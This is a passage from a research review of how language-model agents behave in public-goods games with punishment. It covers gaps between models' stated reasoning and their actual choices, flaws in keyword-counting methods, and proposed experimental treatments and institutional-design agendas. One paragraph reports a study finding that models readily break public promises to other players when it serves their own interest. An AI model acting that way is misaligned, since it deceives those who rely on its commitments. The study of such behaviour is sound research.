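It is reasonable to read what models write before they choose, because that text becomes part of the input for the decision and can influence it. The text can also reveal a specific misunderstanding, as when the Llama agent wrote that contributing more would directly raise its own earnings. Asking agents to predict what others will contribute, as Hu and colleagues did, helps distinguish agents that predict low contributions from agents that predict high ones but still give little.

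What models say about a game often doesn't match how they play it. Huynh and colleagues asked the models, in separate calls, which had the higher average payoff: meeting the target together, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same. Because the questions came outside the game, the answers show what the models can work out when asked, but may have no connection with how they choose.

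Showing a model the right answer may not help much. In *Bias Cascade*, GLM-5.3 first predicted the direction of the effect in each of 30 social experiments, then received its own predictions when it simulated the participants. Its score, the share of effects in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction, rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, a difference that was not statistically significant.

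Statements to other players are even weaker evidence, because a player can use them to influence what the others do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in games including a public-goods game, and reports that models easily break public promises when doing so serves their own interest.

Counting words also has problems. Hu and colleagues searched the agents' reasoning for Chinese keywords and took a drop in words about risk and self-interest as a sign that, with anchors, agents no longer needed to calculate. But with two anchors, risk words fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 per hundred characters, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Their list of cooperation words includes "contribution", so an agent explaining why it would make no contribution would score as cooperative.

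An agent's stated reasons are most useful for generating predictions that experiments can test. If an agent writes that it gives 20 tokens to avoid punishment, researchers can remove the punishment, or delete that sentence from its reasoning and let it continue. If the agent still gives 20 tokens in both cases, the stated reason probably did not determine its choice.

### Treatments that would separate the explanations

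Researchers could isolate the effect of threatened punishment, without deceiving the players, by announcing that punishment will be allowed only after the last round, when everyone can see the full record. Contributions in all ten rounds would then reflect only the expectation of punishment. They should also ask each player how many punishment points it expects to receive, to identify any that doubt the threat.

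Scripted punishers could assign punishment points to low contributors under one fixed schedule and assign the same number of points at random under another. If contributions rise only under the first schedule, the targeting matters. If they fall after punishment under both, the loss itself or a hostile reaction to it is a better explanation than targeting.

| Explanation for a missing effect | Punishment possible only after the last round | Scripted punishment of low contributors | A further test |
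|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | No change | No change | Gives the same when contributing helps nobody |
| Ceiling effect | No change | No change | Rises once a lower return has reduced giving in both arms |
| Unknown or misunderstood threat | No change | May rise as losses appear in the history | Rises once the prompt explains the rule with a worked example |
| Misdirected punishment | Rises | Rises | Falls when punishment hits generous players |
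| Belief that nobody will punish | No change | Rises after punishment begins | Rises in round one if the prompt guarantees punishment |
| Loss of tokens or goodwill | Rises | Rises, then falls among punished players | Compare punishment with a random loss of tokens |

Varying the severity of punishment would show whether a model's contributions depend on the payoffs or only on the presence of punishment. A player usually gains 0.6 tokens for each token withheld, so the program could deduct 0.3 tokens per token withheld in one version and 0.9 in another. A payoff maximiser should give nothing in the first version and everything in the second, while a model repeating the published result would give more in both than it does without punishment.

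*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) varied the cost of punishment in a game about sharing a restaurant bill. In runs without explicit punishment values, defectors took over by the second iteration. The researchers gave each agent a strategy in words, which the model followed every time. Agents changed strategy by imitating others. The results therefore show how strategies spread through imitation, but leave open whether a model would contribute more on its own as punishment became harsher.

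Removing punishment halfway through a game would test whether contributions depend on continued enforcement. But if the prompt still lists ten rounds in which everyone gave 20 tokens, a language model may keep giving 20 just by continuing the pattern. Half of the groups should therefore start the second half of the game with no history in the prompt. Other groups should get an irrelevant rule change at the same point, in case any announced change leads models to choose their contributions afresh.

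An unfamiliar cover story would make it harder for a model to recognise the experiment. Bin Tareaf approached the same problem by changing payoffs in other games. The story could describe workshops that share a cooling system. Asking how much power each workshop keeps, instead of how much it gives, would also expose a model that simply favours large numbers. Every story needs to be run both with and without punishment, because wording can change the size of effects. In *Bias Cascade*, paraphrasing only the general instruction about playing a role made GLM-5.3's score across the 30 experiments range from 0.22 to 0.59.

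*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, proposes making such variation routine by testing the "model-in-institution" instead of the model alone. The paper, a workshop spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that individually well-behaved agents can still overuse shared computing power, tools or data. The proposed tests would vary the model, the task, the type of resource, the mix of agents, who enforces the rules and how an offender can regain its standing.

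The paper also distinguishes a sanction from the arrangements that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. For example, two groups could have the same fines, but only one might tell players what they did wrong and cancel the fine if they make up the shortfall. If contributions rose only in that group, misunderstanding or lost goodwill would be a likely reason they did not rise in the other. The position paper presents an agenda and no results of this kind, and it states that the aim is not more punishment.

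Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, similarly proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions. Matching matters because researchers can otherwise credit a model or prompt with behaviour that the rules helped to cause. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) warns of this error after finding large differences between sets of rules in a simulated market. Testing every combination of six factors with only two settings each would take 64 versions of an experiment, or 1,536 games at the 24 groups per version that Teo used.
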